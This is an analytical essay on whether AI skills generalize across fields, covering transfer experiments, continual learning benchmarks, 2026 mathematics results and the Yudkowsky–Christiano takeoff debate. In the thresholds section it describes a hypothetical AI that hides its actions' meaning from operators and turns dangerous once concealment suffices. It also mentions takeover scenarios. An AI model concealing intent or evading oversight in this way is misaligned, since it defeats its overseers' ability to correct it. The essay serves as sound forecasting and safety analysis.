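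Some critics suspect that culture took off when it crossed a threshold, much as an epidemic does. Suppose each person who holds an idea passes it to R new people on average. If 1,000 people hold the idea at first, then after ten rounds about 350 will hold it if R is 0.9, and about 2,600 if R is 1.1. A small improvement in language or cooperation could have raised R from below 1 to above 1. Nobody knows whether this happened, or whether anything similar will happen with AI. But a smooth rise in the ability of individual brains, which Pope finds reassuring, is compatible with a sharp change in what people achieve together.

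### A designer instead of evolution

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. He still accepts evolution as proof that certain things are possible, but he offers a different analogy for the details. In it, an imaginary designer called Ev builds the first humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tries out a few groups in Africa, adjusts the design, leaves them alone, and comes back in 2025.

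Ev stands for the programmers who will build AGI. What a person learns in a lifetime corresponds to AI training, and the 100,000 years of civilization correspond to AIs working things out by themselves. Byrnes assumes that 5,000 generations are too few for natural selection to change the design much, so all the farming, physics and spaceflight that Ev finds on her return came from learners whose design she had already finished.

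Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and they sometimes surprise her too. Usually this is because the climate has changed or a new species has moved in. Humans surprise her much more, because they have transformed their own circumstances with things they invented. Byrnes expects developers to be surprised in the same way once an AI can generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without help. (Ev might also dislike what humans now want, but that bears on whether alignment would fail.)

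This analogy avoids Pope's objection because it involves no race between genes and culture. Vinding (2020) raises a different objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He thinks the step that separated us from chimpanzees can happen only once. For example, people went from no understanding of evolution to a detailed science of biology, and he doubts that any later refinement could be as revolutionary, because the basics are now in place. Byrnes rejects a similar objection. He is confident that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked when she returned.

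Vinding may be right about understanding but wrong about power. A civilization that knows the basic principles of biology can keep finding new uses for them, and those new uses would make an AI dangerous.

The story of Ev also has limits. She starts with a learning algorithm that already works, so the story doesn't show how long programmers will need to find one. She is also away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene, and Byrnes grants that this makes a big difference. When she returns, she finds a civilization of eight billion people, none of whom could have built a Moon rocket alone, so the closest AI counterpart would be a very large number of cooperating copies rather than one genius working alone.

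### What models keep from use

Pope means that AI training has no bottleneck like the one our ancestors had. But developers normally freeze a model's weights before release, so whatever it works out with a user disappears unless someone saves it. The amount lost could be large. Byrnes mentions a claim by Character.ai, which offers chatbot companions, that it was serving 20,000 queries per second, or about 1.7 billion a day. Developers can use records of such conversations to train the next model, so the loss isn't total.

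According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers showed in 1989 that a neural network trained on one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier. Many AI products therefore freeze the weights and store notes, past cases or reusable procedures outside the model. To test whether this works, researchers have to distinguish learning from existing ability, since a strong model may do well on a task without having learned anything from the previous one.

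Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once without. Their measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

In one test, a system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels. If it learns what the labels mean, it needs fewer searches for the later questions. Partway through, the experimenters rename and reformat parts of the database, so the system also has to discard what it learned that is no longer true.

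Across six such fields, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full work history in context, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain. The same model achieved 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes. Stored experience often made performance worse, because systems generalized from too little or relied on outdated conclusions. These results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the model's weights.

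*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests agents on longer professional work. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The agents keep notes and skills from task to task, but their weights stay fixed. The best of 17 combinations of model and software, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points. These scores are weaker evidence about learning than those of Asawa and colleagues, since an agent may fail just because the assignment is hard, and a second attempt can help even an agent that learns nothing lasting.

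Changing the weights during use may soon become practical. In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model analyzed its failures on mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space. Weakening that pattern raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day cite this work as a major turning point. However, the model only corrected a tendency to leave answers unfinished, which is far less than teaching itself a new science.

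AI looks unlikely to repeat the human jump through reliable learning during use, even if that removed a bottleneck like the one Pope describes. Suppose a model learns an amount T in training and a further amount U in use, and developers find a way to keep a fraction f of U. Total learning then grows by a factor of 1 + f × U/T. In Pope's account, U/T was about 1.2 billion for our ancestors. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, but T already includes much of what humanity has written down, and a billion conversations about similar things would add much less than a billion times what one adds.

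AI has one advantage over human culture. Copies of a model can share new weights exactly, so f could be close to one, while human teachers fail to pass on most of what they know. Learning while in use would help most with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why an experiment keeps failing in one laboratory.

The calculation also treats all learning as the same. If Byrnes is right that models with frozen weights can't acquire a long series of new concepts that depend on each other, then changing the weights during use would let them learn in a way they now can't. That could matter far more than the increase in the amount of learning.

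### Possibility without a timetable

Human evolution shows that broad ability can arise without targeted training, but not how easily a process without foresight produces it. Only a species that had evolved such ability could ask the question, so we would see the same history even if that outcome were extremely rare.

The analogy is almost useless for predicting when an AI jump would come or how long it would take, because there is no established way to convert evolutionary time into AI development time. If each of the 5,000 generations since Ev left corresponds to one adjustment of a model's weights, the whole rise of civilization fits inside a single training run, but if each corresponds to a new model released every three months, it takes 1,250 years. The human jump was sudden by evolutionary standards, but it lasted thousands of lifetimes, and for most of that time people would have noticed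 little change between their grandparents' world and their own.

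## How far do today's models go beyond what they were trained on?

Researchers can test whether a language model's skills carry over between fields by training it further in one field and comparing its scores in others before and after. If the sciences share a core of general methods, practice in mathematics should also make a model better at chemistry and planning.

The usual starting point is a base model, which has been pre-trained but not post-trained. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 14 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 60.4% to 87.8%. Its scores also rose on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry (from 42.6% to 57.7% on a test called GPQA-Diamond)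 and on programming (from 29.7% to 40.6%), although the training covered neither. The team trained another copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. That copy did nearly as well on the science questions, but its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, whereas reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged.

To summarize how much carries over, Huan and colleagues use an index:

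transfer index = average relative gain on other reasoning tests / average relative gain in mathematics

The index for reinforcement learning was about 80%, but nearly all of that comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. This makes it weak evidence that most of the benefit carried over. Without ACPBench, the index calculated from the team's own scores is about 15%.

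The jump on ACPBench is also suspect. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model, which scored 54.3% before any mathematics training and 66.1% afterwards. The two teams must therefore have prompted or scored it differently. Much of the larger gain probably came from the model learning to give its answers in a form that the scoring program accepts.

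Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but in other areas one model's score often rose while the other's fell. The table gives their percentage scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
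| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Use of software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Gemma, an open model from Google, had already gone through post-training and Qwen hadn't, which may explain part of the difference. Still, nobody could have predicted the changes in planning or tool use from the mathematics scores.

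Results across more models are less encouraging. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to compare 18 open models with their earlier versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in the others. The team then trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from one area. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither carried over to fields like law and medicine. Even the link between mathematics and code isn't reliable. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse.

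One possible explanation is that practice mostly brings out what a model has already read about. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of a model, each on 3,000 problems from one of six fields. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which pre-training covers heavily, improved readily after practice in other fields. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a piece of code will do are much rarer in pre-training, and models needed practice in those specific fields to improve. These results suggest that a model can improve "without targeted training" if that means it has read about a field but never practiced it. They also suggest that improvement is less likely if the model has seen nothing of the field.

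If there is a common core, transfer should also grow as models become more capable. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in a model with 32 billion weights as in one with 7 billion. But both are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so transfer could still grow at higher levels of ability.

### Does training add skills or bring them out?

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model on 5,000 chat requests. A second model scored the quality of each reply without seeing a correct answer. The trained model's score on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. A copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with checked answers did only slightly better, at 79.8%.

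Most of the improvement in mathematics and code came within the first 1,000 prompts. A model is unlikely to learn much mathematics from 1,000 chats, so it probably had the ability already and became more reliable at using it. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors had affected only 1.8% to begin with, so the improvement wasn't just better formatting. The result may therefore not support the idea of a common core, even though chatting and mathematics look so different.

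Another way to look for hidden ability is to let a model try each problem many times. If it has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, then

probability of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, on average, has about a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen's base model solved 73.0% of MATH500 problems on one attempt and 97.8% within 1,024. After mathematics training, it solved 87.1% on one attempt and 96.6% within 1,024. Training made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve.

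On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, training raised the share of problems that Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, although the model had practiced only mathematics. So training sometimes lets a model solve problems that it practically couldn't before, at least when the base model almost never succeeds.

The team explains both gains and losses by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. For a problem x,

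P(success on x) = sum over strategies z of P(z given x) × P(correct answer given x and z)

Practice in mathematics makes a model more likely to use the strategies that work there in other fields too. Its performance in another field improves if that field needs the same strategies and declines if it needs different ones. In 16 attempts at a question, the base model used 3.24 different strategies on average, and the trained model used 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts, but some of those strategies might have appeared if the base model had made more attempts.

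Strategies can also fail to carry over between tasks that look alike. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a model that learned a good way of reasoning on a family of artificial tasks. When the researchers gave it new tasks in exactly the same format, it often stopped reasoning that way.

### Work habits

Experiments with agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks, suggest better generalization. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets and scheduling meetings. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

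It ran a formal test of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%. It added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416, and looked up the same information less often. Checking results and keeping to the goal are useful in almost any job, so these habits could plausibly be part of Soares's core.

Some of the gain in this experiment could be luck, because the team did only one full training run. The model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, before reinforcement learning, and it may have copied its good habits from those attempts.

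*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that work by typing commands. Reinforcement learning on debugging and system administration also improved their work with data and numerical problems. But habits learned in training can hurt performance on tasks they don't suit. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent whose score on an online shopping test fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after it trained in a simple simulated world called BabyAI, because it no longer used the test's commands correctly.

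### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one test generally do well on others, as we would expect if one general ability lay behind performance in many fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

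Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captured about half of the variation. Using a related method, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. In tests of human intelligence, the figure is usually 40–60%.

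It would be a mistake to conclude that AI has more general intelligence than people do. New models beat old ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores rise together. Suppose that K benchmarks measure completely unrelated abilities, but developers work on all of them every year. If release date explains 80% of the variation in each score, any two benchmarks will have a correlation r of 0.8. The share of the variation that one component captures is then

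(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five benchmarks, that is 84%, close to Krakauer's 90%, with no common ability at all.

Comparing only models from the same period can reduce this problem. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, one component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later figure is based on just four models, so it is only weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

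Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component that mostly picks out Anthropic's Claude models. These models were unusually good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which seemed to match the company's priorities. Developers' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries may also be evidence for the contingent world, though they might spend this way even if practice carried over well to other tasks.

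In a contingent world, a system could still master every science if somebody paid for all the practice. But it should be weak at tasks it hasn't practiced, which presumably include taking over the world.

### Proofs, ciphers and puzzles

The most striking achievements of 2026 are much harder to interpret than these experiments, since outsiders don't know what the models practiced.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

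On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found together with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Williams takes seriously the possibility that the proof is such a warning, but also considers that the intelligence behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

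Mathematics is one of the worst fields in which to look for mastery without targeted training, because pre-training covers it heavily, programs can check the answers, and most published work on reinforcement learning for reasoning concentrates on mathematics and code. Still, practice on solved problems could not have shown the models how to solve these, which were in the same field as their exercises but far harder. This supports one part of Soares's forecast, that a system won't need explicit training for its most skilled feats, but it is weak evidence about whether skill carries over from one science to another.

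The Riemann proof also wasn't the work of one system alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler problem and steered the search toward a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the Riemann zeta function as a by-product.

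Historical ciphers are probably a better test, since a company has little reason to train a model to read old diplomatic letters. In *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026), the news agency AFP reported that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

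Solving such a cipher takes knowledge of old languages and the people involved, some statistics, and a willingness to try many keys. A general-purpose model combines these without having been built for the task. However, ciphers resemble mathematics in that a solver can usually tell when the answer is right. A wrong key gives gibberish, and if a cipher simply replaces each letter with another, about 30 letters of English are normally enough to leave only one readable solution. A model that has practiced writing and testing code has also practiced much of the search, even if it has never practiced on ciphers.

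ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz reported the November results in two newsletters, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

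The rise in scores would be strong evidence of generalization if the puzzles were as unfamiliar to the models as they are supposed to be. But eight months is long enough for developers to build thousands of similar puzzles and train their models on them, and the scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from that practice. Researchers have openly trained models on puzzles from the earlier versions. Cheng, Hao and colleagues included ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in their training data for logic, one of the fields in which models hardly improved unless they trained on it directly.

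### Models trained on scientific data

In biology, chemistry and physics, a program can rarely check a new idea, so someone usually has to run an experiment. General-purpose models do very well on exams in these subjects. Hu and colleagues mention a score of about 93% on GPQA-Diamond for GPT-5.2-Pro, far above the scores of the small models in the transfer experiments. But answering questions that experts can already answer is very different from discovering something new, and the best-known AI result in biology still comes from AlphaFold, a specialized system.

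Shirley Ho, who leads the research collaboration Polymathic AI, argues in *Building an AI Polymath* (2026) that systems like GPT-4 and Claude manipulate the patterns in scientific writing but can't reason from first principles about physical, chemical or biological phenomena. She thinks real discoveries will require training on scientific data itself, from telescopes, temperature sensors, medical scanners and simulations. Much of this data is scattered across laboratories in incompatible formats, so somebody has to collect and clean it first.

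Tompa's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* describes Walrus, a model that Polymathic AI released in 2025. Polymathic AI trained it on 15 terabytes of simulations covering 19 physical scenarios. Walrus predicts the movement of fluids and things that behave like them, from merging stars to colonies of bacteria. Another of the group's models, AION-1, learned from telescope images and the spectra of stars, and can estimate a galaxy's mass and its distance from Earth.

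Ho's argument gives reasons both for and against the forecast. If she is right, a system won't master physics by reading, and mastering many sciences will take a great deal of targeted training. But she also expects skill to carry over between sciences, much as someone who knows seven languages finds the eighth easy. In her group's early tests, training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics. The same conservation laws hold in all these fields, so the result is weaker evidence about fields that have less in common, such as bioengineering and psychology.

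Fluid dynamics illustrates why both general-purpose and specialist models may be useful. Williams reports that in September OpenAI solved a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Walrus predicts what a particular fluid will do next, which a proof about the equations doesn't do. But a general-purpose model doesn't have to learn to make these predictions itself if it can run Walrus as a tool. Ho's argument is strongest where no specialist model exists yet and nobody has collected the data to build one.

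### Where the same models are weak

The abilities of the leading systems are very uneven. The model that solved or advanced 372 open problems made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, the best model failed about a fifth of a test that people can complete. The best agent in the *Continual Learning Exam* left most of its tasks unfinished. Williams imagines a world where models solve the hardest mathematics problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

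These gaps don't always last. Advanced mathematics was a weakness of Claude's when Epoch AI did its analysis, but within about a year Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This could have happened because Claude got better in general, as it would in a deep world, or because Anthropic worked on mathematics specifically, as it would have to in a contingent one. Anthropic does now employ mathematicians, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

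So far, models have become more general without mastering every field at once. They are far better at mathematics and code than at other things, and the fields where they are catching up tend to be those where success is easy to recognize. A system that followed this pattern might be superhuman at designing a molecule on a computer but mediocre at getting a laboratory to make it. That weakness would offer some protection against Soares's scenario, but only as long as it lasted.

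### Byrnes's doubts about language models

In January 2025, Byrnes thought language models could generate ideas but couldn't select the good ones and build on them. The results from 2026 count against this view, but not decisively.

Lean did much of the selecting in the Riemann proof, so the proof is weak evidence about Claude's own judgment. OpenAI's manuscripts are a more awkward case for Byrnes. The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of them came with computer-checkable code, which leaves several hundred without it. If the model wrote those without any checking program, it must often have been able to tell good arguments from bad ones by itself, which is much of what Byrnes means by discernment. It did make mistakes, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign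 error.

Byrnes also argues that a model with fixed weights can't acquire a long series of new concepts that depend on one another. The seventeen million lines of proof show that a model can use written records to build an argument with many more dependent steps than it could hold in mind, but a long argument can use familiar concepts throughout. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Claude's proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say whether it contains either. If it turns out to depend on several layers of concepts that Claude invented, it will be strong evidence against Byrnes's argument.

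His broadest claim, that language models lack the core of intelligence and will never reach superintelligence, still stands because it covers every field. It would become hard to defend if a language model built up a new body of knowledge in a subject where neither a program nor a person could easily check its work.

### An experiment to separate generalization from broad training

All the transfer studies above have the same weakness, which is that the base models had already read about nearly every field on which the researchers tested them. The following measure shows why this matters:

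share of gain = (score after practice elsewhere − score before) / (score after practice in the field − score before)

A share near 1 means that practice in another field helps as much as practice in the field itself, and a share near 0 means that it doesn't help. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, chat practice produced 93% of the gain on MATH500 that mathematics practice did. Mathematics practice produced only 45% of the gain that chat practice did on AlpacaEval, a test of chat. Even the 93% may owe more to text the model had already been trained on than to any general method of thinking.

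Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that can't have been in their training data, but points out that outsiders don't know what would count as unusual. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a field. They might simulate a world on a computer, give it its own chemistry with a few dozen imaginary elements and laws for how they react, and then write a textbook about it. Since no other text mentions these elements, researchers wouldn't have to filter anything out of the pre-training data.

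The researchers would start with several copies of one model. All would first learn the format for answers, so that skill at formatting couldn't be mistaken for knowledge. One copy would then get no further training, another would practice on mathematics, code and real science, and a third would practice on the invented chemistry, using as much computing power as the second. The researchers would test each copy twice on designing new compounds, once with the textbook and once with only experiments in the simulation. The test with the textbook matches the looser reading of Soares's forecast, and the test without it matches the strict one.

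The chemistry should come in two versions. In one, mass and energy stay constant, as in our world. In the other they don't, so a model that relies on its knowledge of real chemistry will go wrong. If practice in other areas helps only in the familiar version, it has brought out what the model already knew about our world. If it helps about as much in both, the model has learned something about how to investigate. The researchers would have to repeat the test with several base models, because Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to the same mathematics problems, and with models of very different sizes. On Soares's view, the ratio of the gain in the strange version to the gain in the familiar one should rise toward 1 as models become more capable. If this ratio stays near 0 even for the largest models, the breadth of today's systems comes mostly from the breadth of their training.

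## Would the ability arrive suddenly or by degrees?

If skill does spread from a few fields to many, the spread could take ten years or a single training run. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level a "takeoff", and they were arguing about its speed long before language models could write a coherent page.

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a single project to hit on a program that could improve itself, and to go from obscurity to overwhelming power very quickly. Hanson thought of intelligence as many separate pieces of know-how. He expected thousands of firms to discover these pieces, sell them and copy them from one another, so the whole economy would speed up together. Neither convinced the other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano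 On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up Hanson's side, with a long essay in 2018 and a debate with Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### A worse version first

Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. He also argues that an AI slightly less capable than one that could transform the world would still transform it nearly as much. If both are true, weaker AIs will have drastically changed the world before the first AI able to overpower humanity arrives.

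The first premise is most reliable when many people are trying. Suppose a year's progress comes from n independent discoveries, whose sizes vary by about as much as their average size. The year's total will then typically differ from its expected value by a fraction of

1 / √n

If discoveries arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number per year typically varies by about 50% when the average is four, but by only 1% when it is 10,000. Thousands of people now work on AI, so on this reasoning progress should look smooth. But the reasoning fails if one discovery matters more than all the others combined, which is roughly what Soares and Yudkowsky believe about the core of general intelligence.

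Christiano considers the jump from chimpanzees to humans the best argument against his view. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can.

He also proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

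Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay ordinary until AI kills everyone, partly because he expects AI's abilities to leap and partly because he thinks institutions will keep weaker AI from having much effect. He points out that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. Because world output depends on adoption as well as ability, the test would indicate a fast takeoff even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly for a decade and regulators had kept most of them out of use.

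Yudkowsky also rejects Christiano's second premise. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. A machine can likewise share nearly all its parts with its successor and have almost none of the successor's effect.

The two also disagree about where AI stands in its history. Christiano accepts that the Wright brothers' plane flew when earlier ones hadn't, but it was a poor prototype, and aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment. He thinks AI has already had its first flight and companies are now making the long series of improvements that follows. Yudkowsky thinks the first flight of AGI may still be ahead. If so, we can learn as little about AGI from the steady progress of language models as people could learn about airplanes from the steady progress of steamships.

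### Thresholds and overhangs

A small improvement can have an enormous effect if it crosses a threshold. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each one causes. After n generations,

size of reaction = starting size × kⁿ

If k is 0.98, the reaction shrinks to about 0.00004 of its starting size in 500 generations. If k is 1.02, only about 4% higher, the reaction grows about 20,000-fold. Yudkowsky grants that a slightly worse version came before the first working reactor, but it was the same pile of uranium and graphite an hour earlier.

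Christiano's side replies that such thresholds are rare and that anyone who knows of one should predict a jump there. The physicists in Chicago understood k and measured it as they built the reactor. Nobody has found an equivalent number for general intelligence, although the rate at which AI research speeds up further AI research is an obvious candidate.

An AI's behavior can change suddenly even if its abilities grow gradually. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it. A later system that can hide everything has good reason to act. It is only slightly better at concealment, but people watching would see a sudden change from harmless to dangerous behavior.

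The bottleneck that Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind describe, where one missing skill holds back many others, can also produce a jump. Researchers call the idle abilities that build up behind it an overhang. Suppose a project requires six skills, and a system has a 95% chance of getting each of the first five right and a chance q of getting the sixth right. Then

chance of success = 0.95⁵ × q

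If q is 1%, the system succeeds less than 1% of the time. If q rises to 90%, it succeeds about 70% of the time, both on this project and on every other project of this kind that was held back by the same missing skill. A buildup of computing power can also lead to a sudden jump. If somebody finds a much more efficient method after companies have filled data centers with chips for the old one, those companies can run the new method at a huge scale almost at once.

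But a skill whose absence holds back so many others is worth a lot of money, so developers have a strong reason to work on it early. They would probably raise q from 1% to 90% over several generations of models, and the ability would improve steeply over that period instead of appearing all at once. An overhang is most likely to cause a sudden jump if nobody realizes which skill is missing.

### Jumps in other technologies

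AI Impacts, a research group, went looking for jumps in the history of technology. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace reports on 37 trends. The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new record − record the old trend predicted) / progress per year on the old trend

Ten events clearly moved a trend forward by more than a century of progress at its earlier pace. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons. On a scale where TNT counts as 1, the relative power of explosives had risen from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at that pace. The other nine events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and a German gun in the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the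 previous known record was about one mile.

Several of these jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a good ocean liner in 1909. Planes got faster every year, but they couldn't compete for the record across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, because a missile can't fly that far unless it flies extremely fast. Grace thinks someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

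About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large and clear jump, and such jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's progress. These figures overstate what to expect from an ordinary technology, because the group mostly studied trends that people had suggested as likely examples of jumps, but they do show that jumps sometimes happen.

The pattern partly supports Christiano's view. Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in measures closer to what people wanted from the products. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps of all sizes per trend, while other measures averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons brought a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. The two AI trends in the survey, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

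Sharp changes in the rate of progress were common, however. They happened in 15 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. The brightest artificial light, for example, improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. If AI does jump, these trends suggest that progress will probably be faster afterward than before.

### Jumps that depend on the scoring

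For a time, language models seemed to provide direct evidence of jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. GPT-3 models, for instance, could hardly do three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If an answer has n tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

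chance of a correct answer = pⁿ

If an answer is 20 tokens long and every token must be right, raising the chance of getting each token right from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 12% to 82%. When the researchers gave partial credit, most of the sudden rises became smooth. They also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them more harshly.

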